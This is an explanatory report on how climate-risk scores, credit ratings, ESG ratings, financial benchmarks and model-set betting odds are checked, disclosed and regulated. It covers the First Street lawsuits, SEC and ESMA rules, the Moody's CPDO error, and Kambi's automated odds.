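In September 2024, Zillow agreed to show First Street's climate-risk scores. RISMedia's *zillow removes climate risk scores* (2025) reports that Zillow presented the models as peer-reviewed work by leading scientists. Zillow removed the scores from more than a million listings in November 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Hot Air's *Zillow Stops Providing Climate Risk Scores* (2025). Its listings now show the FEMA flood zone and a link to First Street's website, according to the real estate news site Inman.

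The change followed a complaint from the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, a database of homes for sale that brokers and agents fund. Its chief executive, Art Carter, told Inman that entire neighborhoods that had not flooded for 40 or 50 years had a predicted 50% chance of flooding that year and a 99% chance within five years. Most of these predictions had been in place for almost five years.

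Carter's objection is serious and amounts to a rough back-test. A home with a 50% yearly chance of flooding would stay dry for five years only about 3% of the time. Climate change could explain some of the dry decades before that. If the yearly chance used to be 5%, a home would have had a 13% chance of staying dry for 40 years, but the risk would then have had to rise tenfold. The model may also have counted shallow water that nobody recorded as a flood. Carter did not tell Inman how many neighborhoods were affected, so readers can't judge how common the problem was.

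The listing service had power over Zillow because Zillow depends on it for data. A Zillow spokesperson said the change was meant to meet listing services' varying requirements, and did not say that the scores were wrong. Agents had also complained that the scores hurt sales. A body funded by people who earn sales commissions has good reason to challenge scores that are too high but little reason to challenge ones that are too low, and buyers have no equivalent body to represent them.

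Redfin publicly reaffirmed that it would keep the scores, and Realtor.com was still showing them after Zillow's change. A buyer can therefore see a score of 9 for a home on one website and only a link for it on another.

Nebraska cites Zillow's own research as evidence that the scores hurt sellers. Among homes listed in June 2024, 52% of those with high flood risk had sold by March 2025, compared with 71% of those with low risk. But a gap has existed since at least 2018, before First Street published its scores, and buyers may avoid flood-prone homes because of past damage or insurance costs. A randomized experiment at Redfin isolates the effect of the scores much better.

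### The Nebraska and Florida lawsuits

Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, sued First Street on August 27, 2026, under the state's consumer protection and deceptive trade practices laws. The suit alleges that First Street persuaded people to trust its scores without disclosing their limits. The state says it does not expect perfect accuracy.

| What Nebraska says First Street hid or misstated | First Street's position |
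|---|---|
| Its predictions are well above past claims and other models' results | A warming climate can raise the risk to homes that have never flooded, and government maps differ mainly on small streams |
| The scores leave out flood-proofing and use incomplete data | Each property has its own inputs, even next door, and buyers of a full report can customize the details |
| Nobody peer-reviewed the scores for individual homes | Its methods build on published, peer-reviewed research |
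| Much of the supporting data is secret or behind a paywall | Its models are transparent, and the basic scores are free |
| Owners have no meaningful way to dispute a score | The scores are objective assessments, so as a rule it does not change them on individual request |

In February 2023, Eby said First Street put everything it did through peer review. The company did not submit the paper on its wind model to a journal until that August, and the journal published it in November.

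Some of Nebraska's other arguments are weaker. The state says an Omaha home's score of 6 contradicts the 74% chance of flooding shown beside it, because First Street gives a 6 or higher to homes with at least a 99% chance. But a home with a lower chance could also score 6, for example if the water would be deep.

Nebraska also points out that First Street lists coastal flooding as a hazard in South Sioux City, about 1,000 miles from the ocean, and once reported that 34 of the 32 facilities in another town were at risk. These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the pages before publishing them, but they reveal little about how accurate the flood simulation is.

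First Street has a reasonable argument for refusing to change scores on request. Sellers with high scores have a strong motive to complain, while almost nobody asks for a higher score, so giving in to persistent owners would make the scores too low on average. But this argument doesn't apply to errors such as a wrong address or a ditch wrongly mapped through a house. First Street removed a score over a similar ditch error after a complaint to the Better Business Bureau, a US organization that handles consumer complaints. In the examples Nebraska gives, the company made corrections after press coverage or a public complaint, so owners who only emailed may have been treated worse.

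Paying customers can enter better details about a home in their own report, but this doesn't directly change the public score. An owner's corrections on Zillow can change the public Zestimate.

Nebraska wants a jury trial and asks the court to:

- ban the deceptive practices permanently
- impose a civil penalty for each violation
- make First Street return money it gained through them
- make it pay the state's legal costs

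The refunds would go to people whose money First Street received. A seller who never bought anything from the company but accepted $20,000 less because of a wrong score would apparently get no refund.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a similar suit on October 23, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026). Florida goes further than Nebraska by accusing First Street of "climate chicanery" and of profiting from "fake" risks. It also argues that bad scores could affect residents' insurance, because insurers use the company's data. MSCI did not respond to reporters' request for comment.

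Florida had objected to forward-looking flood estimates before, when its then Attorney General, Ashley Moody, joined nine other states in suing FEMA over its newer method of pricing flood insurance. The states said the method ignored observed floods "in favor of future flood hypotheticals". Florida may therefore object partly to prediction itself, and disclosure would not resolve that objection.

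Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, told the reporters she was concerned about First Street's marketing, but that a suit like this could discourage companies from providing climate-risk data at all. She also said that scientific models can disagree without anyone intending to deceive. As of early December 2026, neither court appears to have ruled on the claims.

### What the company would have to disclose

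First Street argues that hiding risk harms buyers, who then learn about a flood hazard only after they own the house. The argument is sound, but its strength depends on the score's accuracy. Suppose a home's flood losses will average $800 a year, which a buyer treats as equivalent to $16,000 today. A buyer who doesn't know about the risk overpays by $16,000. If a score leads the buyer to expect twice the true losses, the buyer takes $32,000 off the offer and the seller gets $16,000 less than the home is worth. Showing a score with that much error does as much harm as hiding it, but showing one with a smaller error does less.

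A general warning that "models are uncertain" would therefore not be enough, because it would be the same for a reliable score and an unreliable one. A useful disclosure would need to include:

- **The probability behind the score.** "About a 4% chance each year, with water up to a foot deep" is easier to check than a 6.
- **A confidence level for that home.** First Street apparently knew that its model worked poorly around the Asheville house. It could mark such homes or withhold their scores, as Zillow does when its range is too wide.
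- **The facts used.** The owner needs to see the building's location, ground height and floor height, and a list of what the model left out, such as drains.
- **A record of past predictions.** The company should test the scores' calibration against later floods and publish the results by region. This would answer Carter's objection better than a claim of peer review.
- **The FEMA zone, with a reason for any difference.** "FEMA's map does not cover heavy rain here" would help a buyer decide which to believe.

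The disclosure would also have to appear wherever the score does. A careful explanation on First Street's help pages does little for someone who sees only the number on Redfin, so First Street would need to require websites that use its data to show the main points.

Such a disclosure would address most of Nebraska's complaint, including the claims about accuracy, transparency and peer review. But an owner whose score depends on a wrong fact would still need a correction, because buyers may avoid a house rated 9 even when the rating is carefully explained. FEMA lets owners challenge their flood zone with a survey of the ground's height. First Street could likewise accept evidence from a licensed surveyor and recalculate the score using the same model as for every other house, so that owners could correct errors but not bargain for a lower number.

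## Registration of firms that publish credit ratings, ESG ratings and benchmarks

No US regulator approves First Street's scores or supervises First Street as a publisher of them. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely companies, governments and securities are to default, are regulated more strictly than First Street but less strictly than hurricane models, which Florida inspects line by line. Regulators register and inspect the agencies but do not approve their ratings. The EU takes a similar approach to ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, and to benchmarks, the published rates and indexes used to price or settle contracts.

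### Why regulators supervise the agency and not the rating

Florida's experts can spend three days on one hurricane model because there are few models and each is used for years. Credit ratings are harder to review individually because a large agency has many thousands outstanding and changes them as news arrives. Agencies also rate government debt, so a government that could reject an agency's methods could press it for a better rating. US law therefore bars the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, from regulating the substance of credit ratings or the methods behind them. EU law contains a similar ban.

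A US credit rating agency can choose to register with the SEC as a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". Ten agencies were registered at the end of 2024, including the three largest, S&P, Moody's and Fitch. The SEC must grant registration unless, for example, it finds that the agency lacks the money or management to produce ratings with integrity and follow its own published methods. SEC staff examine every registered agency at least once a year. SEC staff (2025) wrote in their report on the 2024 examinations that they do not assess the quality of ratings or models, and that registration is not a "seal of approval".

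An agency can therefore pass or fail an examination based on how faithfully it follows its method, whether or not the method is good. Many institutions still treat registration as approval. State insurance regulators, for example, use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against a bond, and SEC staff note that registration was the only criterion those regulators used to accept agencies.

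The resources test can still restrain an agency. Egan-Jones, a small registered agency, lost permission to rate government debt and asset-backed securities more than a decade ago and applied to regain it. In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether the company had adequate resources and planned a hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). Egan-Jones later responded to the SEC's decision by outlining a "path to registration", which suggests that the SEC did not approve its application.

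### What US agencies must publish

Each year, a registered agency must publish default and transition rates to show how its past ratings performed. The default rate is the share of borrowers in each grade that failed to pay, and the transition rate is the share that moved to another grade. The agency must also put its rating histories on its website, free and in a format that software can read. It can wait 12 months before adding a rating that the borrower or the security's seller paid for, and 24 months before adding any other rating.

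With each new or changed rating, the agency must publish a form with 15 numbered items, which eCFR's *§ 240.17g-7 Disclosure requirements* sets out. They include:

- the version of the method used, and its main assumptions
- how reliable the data were, and what was missing
- who paid for the rating
- the expected probability of default and the expected loss if a default happens
- the five assumptions that would change the rating most if they proved wrong, with examples of the effect

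The person responsible for the rating must also sign a statement that it was based solely on the merits of what the agency rated.

This is more than US law requires for any of the other reference numbers described so far. The item on assumptions is especially useful because an investor who disagrees with one can estimate how the rating would change. Surveyors, appraisers and lenders don't have to give their clients anything similar. However, an agency doesn't have to produce the form for a foreign borrower's securities if it reasonably concludes that all sales will take place outside the United States.

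### Checking a grade against defaults

Outsiders can use published default rates to test credit ratings without seeing the model. These ratings usually come from older statistical models and a committee of analysts, but the test works for any method. In a hypothetical example, two agencies each rate 1,000 similar companies in each of three grades, and an investor counts the defaults over five years.

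| Grade | Past five-year default rate | Defaults expected per 1,000 | Actual defaults, agency A | Actual defaults, agency B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| BBB | 2% | 20 | 23 | 22 |
| BB | 7% | 70 | 140 | 75 |

Agency A's ratings are in the right order, but its BB companies defaulted twice as often as BB companies had in the past. A recession could explain that if agency B's defaults had doubled too, but they barely rose, so agency A has probably been giving BB to companies that deserved a lower grade. The investor learns little from the row for A-rated companies because a difference of one or two defaults could easily be chance.

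As with credit scores, one default can't show that a rating was wrong. Checking ratings against defaults is also slow, and it is weakest for the best grades, which investors rely on most.

Comparing the same grade across different kinds of debt can reveal large differences in default rates. S&P Global reports that, from 1981 to 2024, 0.34% of companies rated AAA, its top grade, defaulted within five years. For structured finance, meaning securities backed by pools of loans, the AAA figure is 3.49%, about ten times as high. These figures include securities rated before the 2008 financial crisis, with methods the agency has since changed. SEC rules in force since 2015 require agencies to have procedures for applying each grade consistently to all types of debt, so the fairest comparison would use only securities rated since then.

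Low grades also carry information about default risk. Of the 130 rated companies that defaulted in 2024, 97 had started the year in S&P's lowest category above default, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025).

Transition rates are easier to misread. KBRA (2026), a medium-sized US agency, reports that more than 99.3% of the securities it first rated AAA kept that rating over one year. Stability is desirable if the ratings were right, but an agency that never corrected its mistakes would also have very stable ratings.

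### The coding error at Moody's

Moody's refused to admit a mistake in a case that the SEC (2010) described in a report of investigation. In 2006 Moody's began rating constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs). A CPDO company sold notes to investors, kept the money in safe assets, and earned income by insuring other parties against defaults among a large group of companies. It used leverage, which multiplied its gains and losses. The notes paid two percentage points more than a near risk-free rate, but Moody's gave the first of them Aaa, its highest grade. By the end of the year it had rated the notes of 12 such companies.

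Moody's had built a new model for these notes, without machine learning. In January 2007, an analyst in New York found a coding error while investigating why the model's results differed from those of an investment bank's model. The error had raised the model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, or steps on the rating scale, for 11 of the 12 companies, whose notes were worth just under $1 billion. An Aaa rating that was 3.5 notches too high should have been between Aa3 and A1.

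| Date | What Moody's did |
|---|---|
| February 12, 2007 | Corrected the code but left the ratings unchanged |
| April 27, 2007 | A committee in Europe voted not to downgrade the notes |
| June 2007 | Applied to the SEC for registration |
| September 24, 2007 | Received its registration |
| January 2008 | Began downgrading the notes, citing market conditions |
| July 1, 2008 | Admitted that committee members had considered inappropriate factors |

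The committee was worried about the agency's reputation. One member wrote in an email that they would rather accept more lenient assumptions than allow "a hint that the model has a bug". The notes were performing well, so a downgrade would have been hard to justify without announcing the error. The public learned of the error from the *Financial Times* on May 20, 2008, 16 months after the analyst found it.

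Default statistics could not have exposed this error in time, because the notes had not defaulted and there were only a dozen issuers. Moody's found it because an outsider's model of the same product gave different results. Few people who rely on a rating can make such a comparison.

The SEC did not bring a fraud case because it was unsure that it had jurisdiction over conduct in Europe. It later adopted Rule 17g-8 to address this kind of concealment. The rule, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), requires rating agencies to have procedures reasonably designed to ensure that they promptly post notice of a significant error in a method or model if it may change current ratings. A rating agency's board, or an equivalent body, must also approve its models. With such a notice, investors could have known about the Moody's error early in 2007 and decided whether to sell.

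The rule lets the agency decide which errors are significant, and a committee that wanted to keep a rating could convince itself that an error would not affect it. The word "may" should rule out that excuse, because an error of up to 3.5 notches could change a rating. A harder problem is that outsiders can't tell when an agency has failed to post a notice.

The rule took effect in June 2015, but in the 2024 examinations SEC staff found that one of the three largest agencies still had no procedure that fully covered it. The agency's procedure left out some types of error and did not provide for prompt notice on its website. Staff told the agency to fix this but did not count it as a material deficiency, and their report does not name the agency.

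Moody's handled its next coding error differently, announcing it before any rule required disclosure. On September 4, 2008, it said it had found an error in a model it used to monitor CPDOs and put €854 million of notes under review for downgrades of one or two notches, according to *CPDOs under review as Moody's announces further error*, a Risk.net report. Publicity about the earlier error may have prompted the announcement.

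### Europe's rules on testing and errors

The EU's Credit Rating Agencies Regulation, adopted in 2009, goes further than US law on testing. Agencies must use rigorous, systematic and continuous methods and validate them against historical experience, including by back-testing. The detailed rules cover both ranking power and calibration. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the agencies, can therefore object if an agency does no serious back-testing, but it cannot tell the agency which method to use or which rating to give.

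Back-testing works well for ordinary companies, but it would have been little help with CPDOs, which had no history. For debt with few defaults, agencies have to rely more on other evidence, such as how sensitive the rating is to each assumption. Florida's commission faces a similar problem with rare hurricanes.

EU law is also more demanding about errors. An agency that finds an error in its method, or in how it applied the method, must immediately tell ESMA and the affected borrowers. If the error affects ratings, the agency must also publish the error and correct the ratings. ESMA can ask why an agency hasn't published an error it reported, which makes concealment riskier than it was for the Moody's committee. Borrowers also get at least a full working day before publication to point out factual mistakes in a rating, a right that homeowners don't have with First Street's scores.

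Anyone can look up public ratings for free on ESMA's European Rating Platform, and ESMA also publishes default and transition statistics that the agencies report. Having the data in one place makes agencies easier to compare. But the data are complete and accurate only if the agencies' submissions are. On July 2, 2026, ESMA (2026) announced a fine of €2,145,000 for the German branch of Moody's, which had failed to provide complete, accurate and up-to-date data. SEC staff found a similar problem in the United States, where one of the three largest agencies had left a significant number of ratings out of its published histories for several years.

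WatersTechnology's *ESMA Fines Moody’s €1.24M for Credit Ratings Breaches* reports that ESMA also fined Moody's over 19 ratings it issued between June 2011 and December 2013 without publishing the method behind them.

### Whether agencies must disclose AI

Rating agencies have publicly focused their AI tools on research and analysis rather than on producing ratings, according to the trade press article *AI comes for credit ratings* (The DESK, 2025). S&P and Fitch have added AI assistants to their research platforms, and Moody's uses generative AI in its credit analysis.

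ESMA issued guidelines in December 2025 on internal controls for rating agencies and benchmark administrators. According to RegAlert's *Final report on guidelines on internal controls for benchmark administrators* (2025), they include expectations about how firms govern AI and have applied since October 1, 2026, in proportion to a firm's size and complexity. Internal controls can help catch errors, but investors can't learn from them whether AI contributed to a rating.

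The US form has no item on AI either. If a machine-learning model determined a rating, existing rules would still require the agency to name the version of the method and its main assumptions, have its board approve the model, and post notice of significant errors.

The rules are much weaker when AI only helps an analyst. Suppose a language model summarizes a 300-page loan agreement and leaves out a clause that lets the borrower move valuable assets beyond the lenders' reach. The committee reads the summary and gives a rating one notch too high. The form would list the loan agreement as a source without showing that no analyst had read all of it. The agency could also argue that it had no duty to post a notice because the mistake was in the information, not the method.

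An agency might also leave an AI tool out of the approval process by treating it as separate from the method. SEC staff found that the board of one medium-sized agency had approved a method without approving a quantitative tool that seemed to have a significant effect on the ratings. The staff did not say that the tool used AI.

The EU AI Act's high-risk category for credit covers systems that assess individual people, so the Act does not fill these gaps for ratings of companies.

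### ESG ratings

The EU requires more disclosure about AI from ESG rating providers, which became subject to Regulation 2024/3005 on July 2, 2026. A provider that uses AI to collect data or produce a rating must publicly disclose that use and its limitations or risks. Providers use a mix of human analysts, simple weighted formulas and machine learning, which can, for example, read company reports or estimate missing figures.

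ESG rating providers need ESMA's authorization or another form of approval to operate in the EU. They must publish their methods, data sources and limitations, and state whether a rating measures the risks a company faces, the company's effect on the world, or both. If they combine environmental, social and governance ratings into one grade, they must also disclose the weight of each. ESMA's *Final Report on Technical Standards under ESG Rating Regulation* (2025) proposes detailed rules for these disclosures, including what providers must give users and rated companies.

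The weights can change a grade a lot. Suppose a company scores 80 out of 100 on the environment, 50 on social matters and 20 on governance.

| | Environment | Social | Governance | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1's weights | 60% | 20% | 20% | 62 |
| Provider 2's weights | 20% | 20% | 60% | 38 |

The two providers agree about the company, and the disclosed weights show that their scores of 62 and 38 differ because they weight the factors differently. An investor who sees only the scores might assume that one provider made a mistake.

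Most real disagreement between ESG ratings arises because providers measure the same subject differently. For example, one may judge a company's treatment of workers by lawsuits and another by staff turnover. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, compared six providers and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Differences in measurement explained 56% of the divergence, differences in the subjects covered explained 38%, and differences in weights explained 6%. Publishing weights therefore addresses the smallest part of the problem. Descriptions of data and indicators should help more, but the regulation reserves the more detailed ones for users and rated companies.

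The regulation requires methods to be rigorous and capable of justification, but it sets no test of whether the ratings are accurate, and ESMA may not interfere with their content. There is a good reason for this, since qualities such as "good governance" have no agreed outcome to check a rating against, as credit ratings have defaults. But parts of a rating can be tested. A provider that estimates a factory's carbon emissions with machine learning could compare its estimates with measured emissions from similar factories. A provider that claims to rate financial risk could check whether companies with poor ratings later suffered more fines or losses. The regulation could have required providers to publish such tests where possible, without telling them how to weigh social matters against the environment.

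The law exempts websites and other third parties that show ESG ratings from an authorized provider, but existing providers had not yet been authorized when it began to apply. On July 1, ESMA issued a statement about how it would apply the exemption until November 2, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA public statement* (2026).

### Benchmarks after LIBOR

A benchmark can be wrong even when its publisher follows the method exactly. The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from each other, and it set the interest on loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day, bankers estimated what their bank would have to pay, and the administrator discarded the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest, without using a statistical model.

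Some banks submitted false estimates, either to profit on contracts tied to LIBOR or to look healthier during the financial crisis. Discarding extreme figures did not prevent this. Suppose 16 banks submit rates, and the administrator drops the top four and the bottom four. A bank in the middle group should submit 3.04% but submits 2.90% instead. It falls into the bottom four, and the highest rate in that group, 2.99%, moves into the average. With eight rates in the average, LIBOR falls by:

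(3.04 − 2.99) ÷ 8 = 0.00625 percentage points

A trader who owes interest on $10 billion at that rate for three months saves $156,250. The false figure itself never entered the average.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of national market regulators, responded in 2013 with 19 principles for financial benchmarks. The main reform was to anchor a benchmark in real transactions wherever possible, because a false trade is expensive and a false estimate costs nothing. Administrators should also:

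- publish the method and explain material changes
- set an order of priority for different kinds of data
- briefly explain, with each published figure, how much market activity it was based on and how far it relied on expert judgment
- keep records, handle complaints and arrange audits
- plan for the benchmark's end

The explanation with each figure is the most useful part for anyone who relies on a model. A daily price based on 400 sales is much stronger evidence than one the administrator estimated because nothing sold, though both may look the same on a screen. Zillow's range serves a similar purpose but doesn't show how many nearby sales the estimate used.

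IOSCO's principles don't bind administrators by themselves. The Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which replaced LIBOR in dollar contracts, follows their central idea by using the actual cost of overnight loans backed by US government debt. Banks stopped submitting rates for dollar LIBOR in June 2023.

The EU turned similar principles into law in its Benchmarks Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Benchmark administrators must be authorized or registered, use data that represent the market the benchmark is meant to measure, and use methods that can be validated, including by back-testing against transactions where appropriate. They must also publish a statement describing what the benchmark measures, when it could become unreliable and where they use discretion.

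Since January 1, 2026, an amendment, Regulation 2025/914, has limited the rules mainly to critical and significant benchmarks, certain commodity benchmarks, and two kinds of EU climate benchmark. A benchmark generally counts as significant if contracts and funds worth at least €50 billion use it, though authorities can designate smaller ones that would be hard to replace. Administrators of some other benchmarks can opt in.

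Exempting smaller benchmarks spares small administrators the cost of complying, and a faulty index does less harm if few contracts depend on it. But size is a poor guide to reliability. Suppose a company uses machine learning to estimate a home price index for one city, and €2 billion of investments pay out according to it. The index would normally fall outside the rules, although it is probably easier to manipulate and harder to check than a major share index built from public prices. Investors would have to rely on their contracts and whatever the company chose to publish.

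### What the public can see and what registration has missed

| Regime | What anyone can see | Required test of accuracy | Public disclosure of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit ratings | Default and transition rates, a form with each public rating, and delayed rating histories | Agencies choose their own, but default rates are public | No specific duty |
| EU credit ratings | Free databases of ratings and default statistics | Validation, including back-testing | No specific duty |
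| EU ESG ratings | Method, sources, weights and limitations | None | Yes |
| EU benchmarks still covered | Main elements of the method, and a statement of what the benchmark measures | Method must be capable of validation | No specific duty |

Investors can check credit ratings better than ESG ratings or benchmarks, because defaults are public and the agencies publish how many occurred in each grade. ESG providers disclose more about AI, but investors can't test ESG ratings this way.

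Registration has done a poor job of stopping agencies from breaking their own rules. Moody's application to the SEC in June 2007 included a policy that a rating's effect on Moody's must not influence the rating decision. Its European rating committee had broken that policy two months earlier. The executive who certified the application did not know about the breach, and the SEC registered Moody's in September.

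Annual examinations have since made such failures easier to find, though not always quickly. In the 2024 examinations, SEC staff reported violations at eight of the ten agencies. A medium-sized agency left out part of its method when rating one company for about five years, even though several committees reviewed the rating in that time. At one of the largest agencies, an analyst voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. Both agencies found these problems themselves and reported them to the staff, whereas the Moody's committee in 2007 had assumed that nobody would find out. This may be the strongest evidence that supervision changes behavior.

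The largest remaining gap is in private ratings, which agencies give to a borrower or a few investors without publishing them. The US disclosure form for a rating goes only to people who can see the rating, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions. Insurers use many private ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold, and small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments, according to SEC staff.

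The NAIC, the state insurance regulators' association, uses ratings to set insurers' capital requirements. In August 2024 it adopted a process for deciding whether a rating is a reasonable assessment of a security's risk, and for replacing one that isn't. The process allows the kind of review of individual ratings that US law forbids the SEC to do. ESMA asked in April 2026 how agencies produce and control private ratings compared with public ones, and whether the rules should change, according to MLex's *Comments on private credit ratings sought by EU financial markets watchdog* (2026). Comments closed on May 31.

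## Betting odds set by models

A match is over in hours, so anyone can quickly compare a bookmaker's odds with the result, whereas investors can wait years for enough defaults to check a credit rating. A bookmaker also loses money when its odds are badly wrong, so it has a more direct reason to be accurate than a rating agency or a property website.

"Odds" can mean a bookmaker's price or a racetrack's morning line. A bookmaker's price is an offer to take bets, and it sets the payout the bookmaker owes if a bet wins. A morning line is the track's forecast of each horse's starting odds, and nobody can bet at it.

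### How a bookmaker's margin works

In US notation, odds of −110 mean that a customer stakes $110 to win $100. The customer has to win 110 ÷ 210, or 52.4%, of such bets to break even. If a bookmaker offers −110 on both sides of an evenly matched game, the two implied probabilities add up to 104.8%, although the true probabilities must add up to 100%. With $110 on each side, the bookmaker collects $220, pays the winner $210 and keeps $10, which is 4.5% of the stakes.

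Stakes rarely balance, so the margin also depends on how accurate the price is. Suppose customers put $330 on the home team and $110 on the visitors. The bookmaker loses $190 if the home team wins and gains $230 if it doesn't. If each team has a 50% chance, the average gain is $20, which is still 4.5% of the stakes. If the home team's true chance is 55%, the bookmaker loses about $1 on average, so an error of five percentage points eliminates the whole margin.

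The margin grows when a customer combines several selections in a parlay, a single bet that pays only if all of them win.

| Selections at −110, each with a 50% chance | Payout per $1 | Fair payout | Share the bookmaker keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.91 | $2 | 4.5% |
| 2 | $3.64 | $4 | 8.9% |
| 4 | $13.28 | $16 | 17.0% |

These figures apply only if the selections are unrelated. A parlay within one match might combine a team's win with a goal by its striker. Each makes the other more likely, so a bookmaker that multiplied the separate odds would pay too much, and it needs a model of how the events are correlated. Customers can work out the margin on a simple bet from the prices of its two sides, but not the margin on a four-part parlay, because nobody offers a price on its opposite.

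### Automated trading at Kambi

Bookmakers call setting and adjusting odds "trading". Kambi, which supplies odds and betting software to about 70 bookmakers and lotteries, has published the clearest figures on how much of this work is now automated. The share of bets placed on AI-generated offers was 4% in 2022, according to Pempus (2026) in *Half Of Sports Bets ‘Traded’ By AI, Industry Tech Giant Says*. It rose from 28% in 2024 to 48% in 2025, according to Kambi's *Annual report and accounts 2025*. It has since reached about three quarters, according to Kambi's *Q2 Report 2026*, which covers April to June.

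The system sets odds, changes them during play, and limits how much a customer can stake on a particular bet. At the 2026 soccer World Cup, Kambi used it to price, manage and settle bets on all 104 matches without manual intervention. Customers staked more than €1 billion through the company's full betting platform and placed more than a million different bets on the final alone, too many for human traders to price by hand.

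These counts are Kambi's own and cover only its network, and the industry has no standard definition of "AI-generated". DraftKings and FanDuel, the two largest US sportsbooks, also use algorithms, but Pempus notes that neither reports what share of its bets is priced that way.

Kambi credits AI with more precise prices, but its partners' higher margin is poor evidence of accuracy. The margin rose from 10.0% of stakes in 2024 to 10.8% in 2025 and 18% at the World Cup. Kambi attributes part of the strong second quarter to results that favored bookmakers, and expects about 11% for the rest of the year. Customers also moved toward parlays, which carry higher margins even when every price is right. Parlays built during a match made up 22% of live bets at this World Cup, compared with 3% in 2022. Bettormetrics, an outside analytics firm whose research Kambi cites, ranked how reliably Kambi's odds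 stayed available, not whether they were correct.

A shared supplier also makes it harder for customers to shop around. As with home-value websites that use the same records, matching odds on two betting sites are weak evidence that the odds are fair, because both sites may have bought them from the same company.

### The Australian regulator's report

The Australian Communications and Media Authority's *AI and interactive gambling* (April 2026) is one of the few official accounts of how bookmakers use AI. It describes models that use live data on injuries, weather and betting activity to produce and distribute odds almost instantly, with little human input. An executive at Sportsbet, which has close to half of Australia's online betting market, said that once the company has a probability, "we apply a margin and sell that price to our customers".

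Better prediction also lets bookmakers offer more bets, such as how many goals a particular player will score. The regulator points out that this gives gamblers more opportunities to bet. More accurate odds can therefore still leave customers worse off overall, because they bet more often and the bookmaker takes a margin on each bet.

The report has weaker evidence on how well the models work. The regulator relied on public statements, interviews, journalism and research, and warns that some providers are reluctant to disclose how they use AI. The report repeats a claim that AI made Betfair Australia's odds 22% more accurate. The source is an article on another company's website, and the figure means little unless the reader knows what Betfair measured. The report is also inconsistent about how new the practice is. It says bookmakers have used sophisticated machine learning for more than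 a decade, but also that experts interviewed in 2021 described AI odds-setting as at an early, exploratory stage.

One of the report's examples shows how unevenly bookmakers disclose AI. Sportsbet offers an AI assistant that answers questions about races, with a notice that the tool has limitations and that customers should not rely on it. The report describes no such notice for odds, although customers stake money on them directly.

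### What a morning line forecasts

At most US racetracks, customers' bets determine the win odds. The track pools the money, takes a cut, and divides the rest among those who backed the winner. Suppose customers bet $100,000 on a race, $25,000 of it on one horse, and the track keeps 20%. If that horse wins, its backers share $80,000 and get $3.20 for each $1 staked, which is odds of 2.2–1. The odds change until the race starts, so the track publishes an estimate of the final odds in advance, called the morning line.

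Anyone can do a first check of a morning line with arithmetic. Odds of 3–1 imply a 25% chance, and the implied chances in a race should add up to a little over 100% because of the track's cut. Most line makers aim for about 120%, according to a column in the Daily Racing Form (2014). Its example is a line of eight horses at 2–1, 5–2, 3–1, 7–2, 4–1, 9–2, 5–1 and 10–1. Their implied chances add up to about 173%, so the horses can't all start at those odds.

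A wrong morning line doesn't change what a winning bet pays, but it can mislead people, because many bettors treat a horse whose odds are well above its line as a bargain. The line matters most in bets that link several races, because bettors have to choose horses for the later races before live odds are available.

### Accuracy before machine learning

*What are the reasons for morning-line odds errors?*, from the racing website Horse Racing Nation, provides a baseline by comparing 46,590 morning lines from 38 tracks between November 2020 and June 2022 with the final odds. After both were converted to probabilities, the morning line explained 65.8% of the variation in the final odds (R² = 0.658).

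R² tests how well a forecast ranks horses more than how well it is calibrated. Suppose five horses start at odds that imply 60%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the morning line gave them 42%, 27%, 19.5%, 17% and 14.5%. Both sets add up to 120%, so both average 24%. Each forecast is exactly halfway between the final figure and that average, which makes R² for the race 100%, even though the line showed the favorite at about 7–5 and it started at 2–3.

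The website also measured the size of the errors directly and found that they were larger when horses dropped out after the track had published the line, especially if a favorite dropped out, because its backers' money moved to the other horses. Errors were smaller in races with more runners or larger betting pools. Their size depended far more on the track than on the type of race. Among the large circuits, New York's lines had the smallest errors and Southern California's the largest, even after allowing for the number of runners and the amount bet.

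Final odds are a sensible target for the morning line because they predict races well. Inpredictable's *Handicapping the Handicappers* (2019) tested a simple model that used only horses' past odds and finishing margins, ignoring jockey, track and distance. The model was about as accurate as the average morning line maker, and the betting market was more accurate than both. But bettors see the morning line before they bet. If some of them follow it, the final odds move toward it and the line looks more accurate than it was, as happens when sale prices move toward the Zestimate.

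### Tests of computer-made lines

Computers were making morning lines well before the recent interest in AI. TrackMaster, owned by the racing data company Equibase, built a computer-made line for harness racing, in which horses pull a two-wheeled cart. It used linear regression, an older statistical method, with 75 variables. In a test on 2011 races, TrackMaster's line was closer to the final odds than the track's own line at 66 of 82 tracks, according to the Daily Racing Form.

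*Horse Ratings* (Siegel, 2018), by TrackMaster's president, reports that about 19 tracks used the company's automated line by 2017 and that they accounted for half of all US harness starts. Siegel counted a line as bad if it missed by more than 10 steps on a scale of common odds, for example 3–1 for a horse that started at 15–1. Bad lines made up 1.3% of starts where TrackMaster set the line and 3.1% where people did. Both figures exclude races in which a horse dropped out, which would have been harder to forecast.

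That comparison could partly reflect other differences between the tracks that chose the software and those that didn't. Two tracks that switched during 2017 provide a better test.

| Track | Average miss, computer line | Average miss, human line | Change in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dover Downs | 4.16 steps (843 races) | 5.61 steps (416 races) | Computer to human |
| Meadowlands | 3.59 steps (450 races) | 4.33 steps (573 races) | Human to computer |

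The automated line did better at both tracks. One track switched to it and the other switched away from it, so a general trend over the year can't explain the result. The seller of the software produced the figures, but the case for the automated line is still fairly good.

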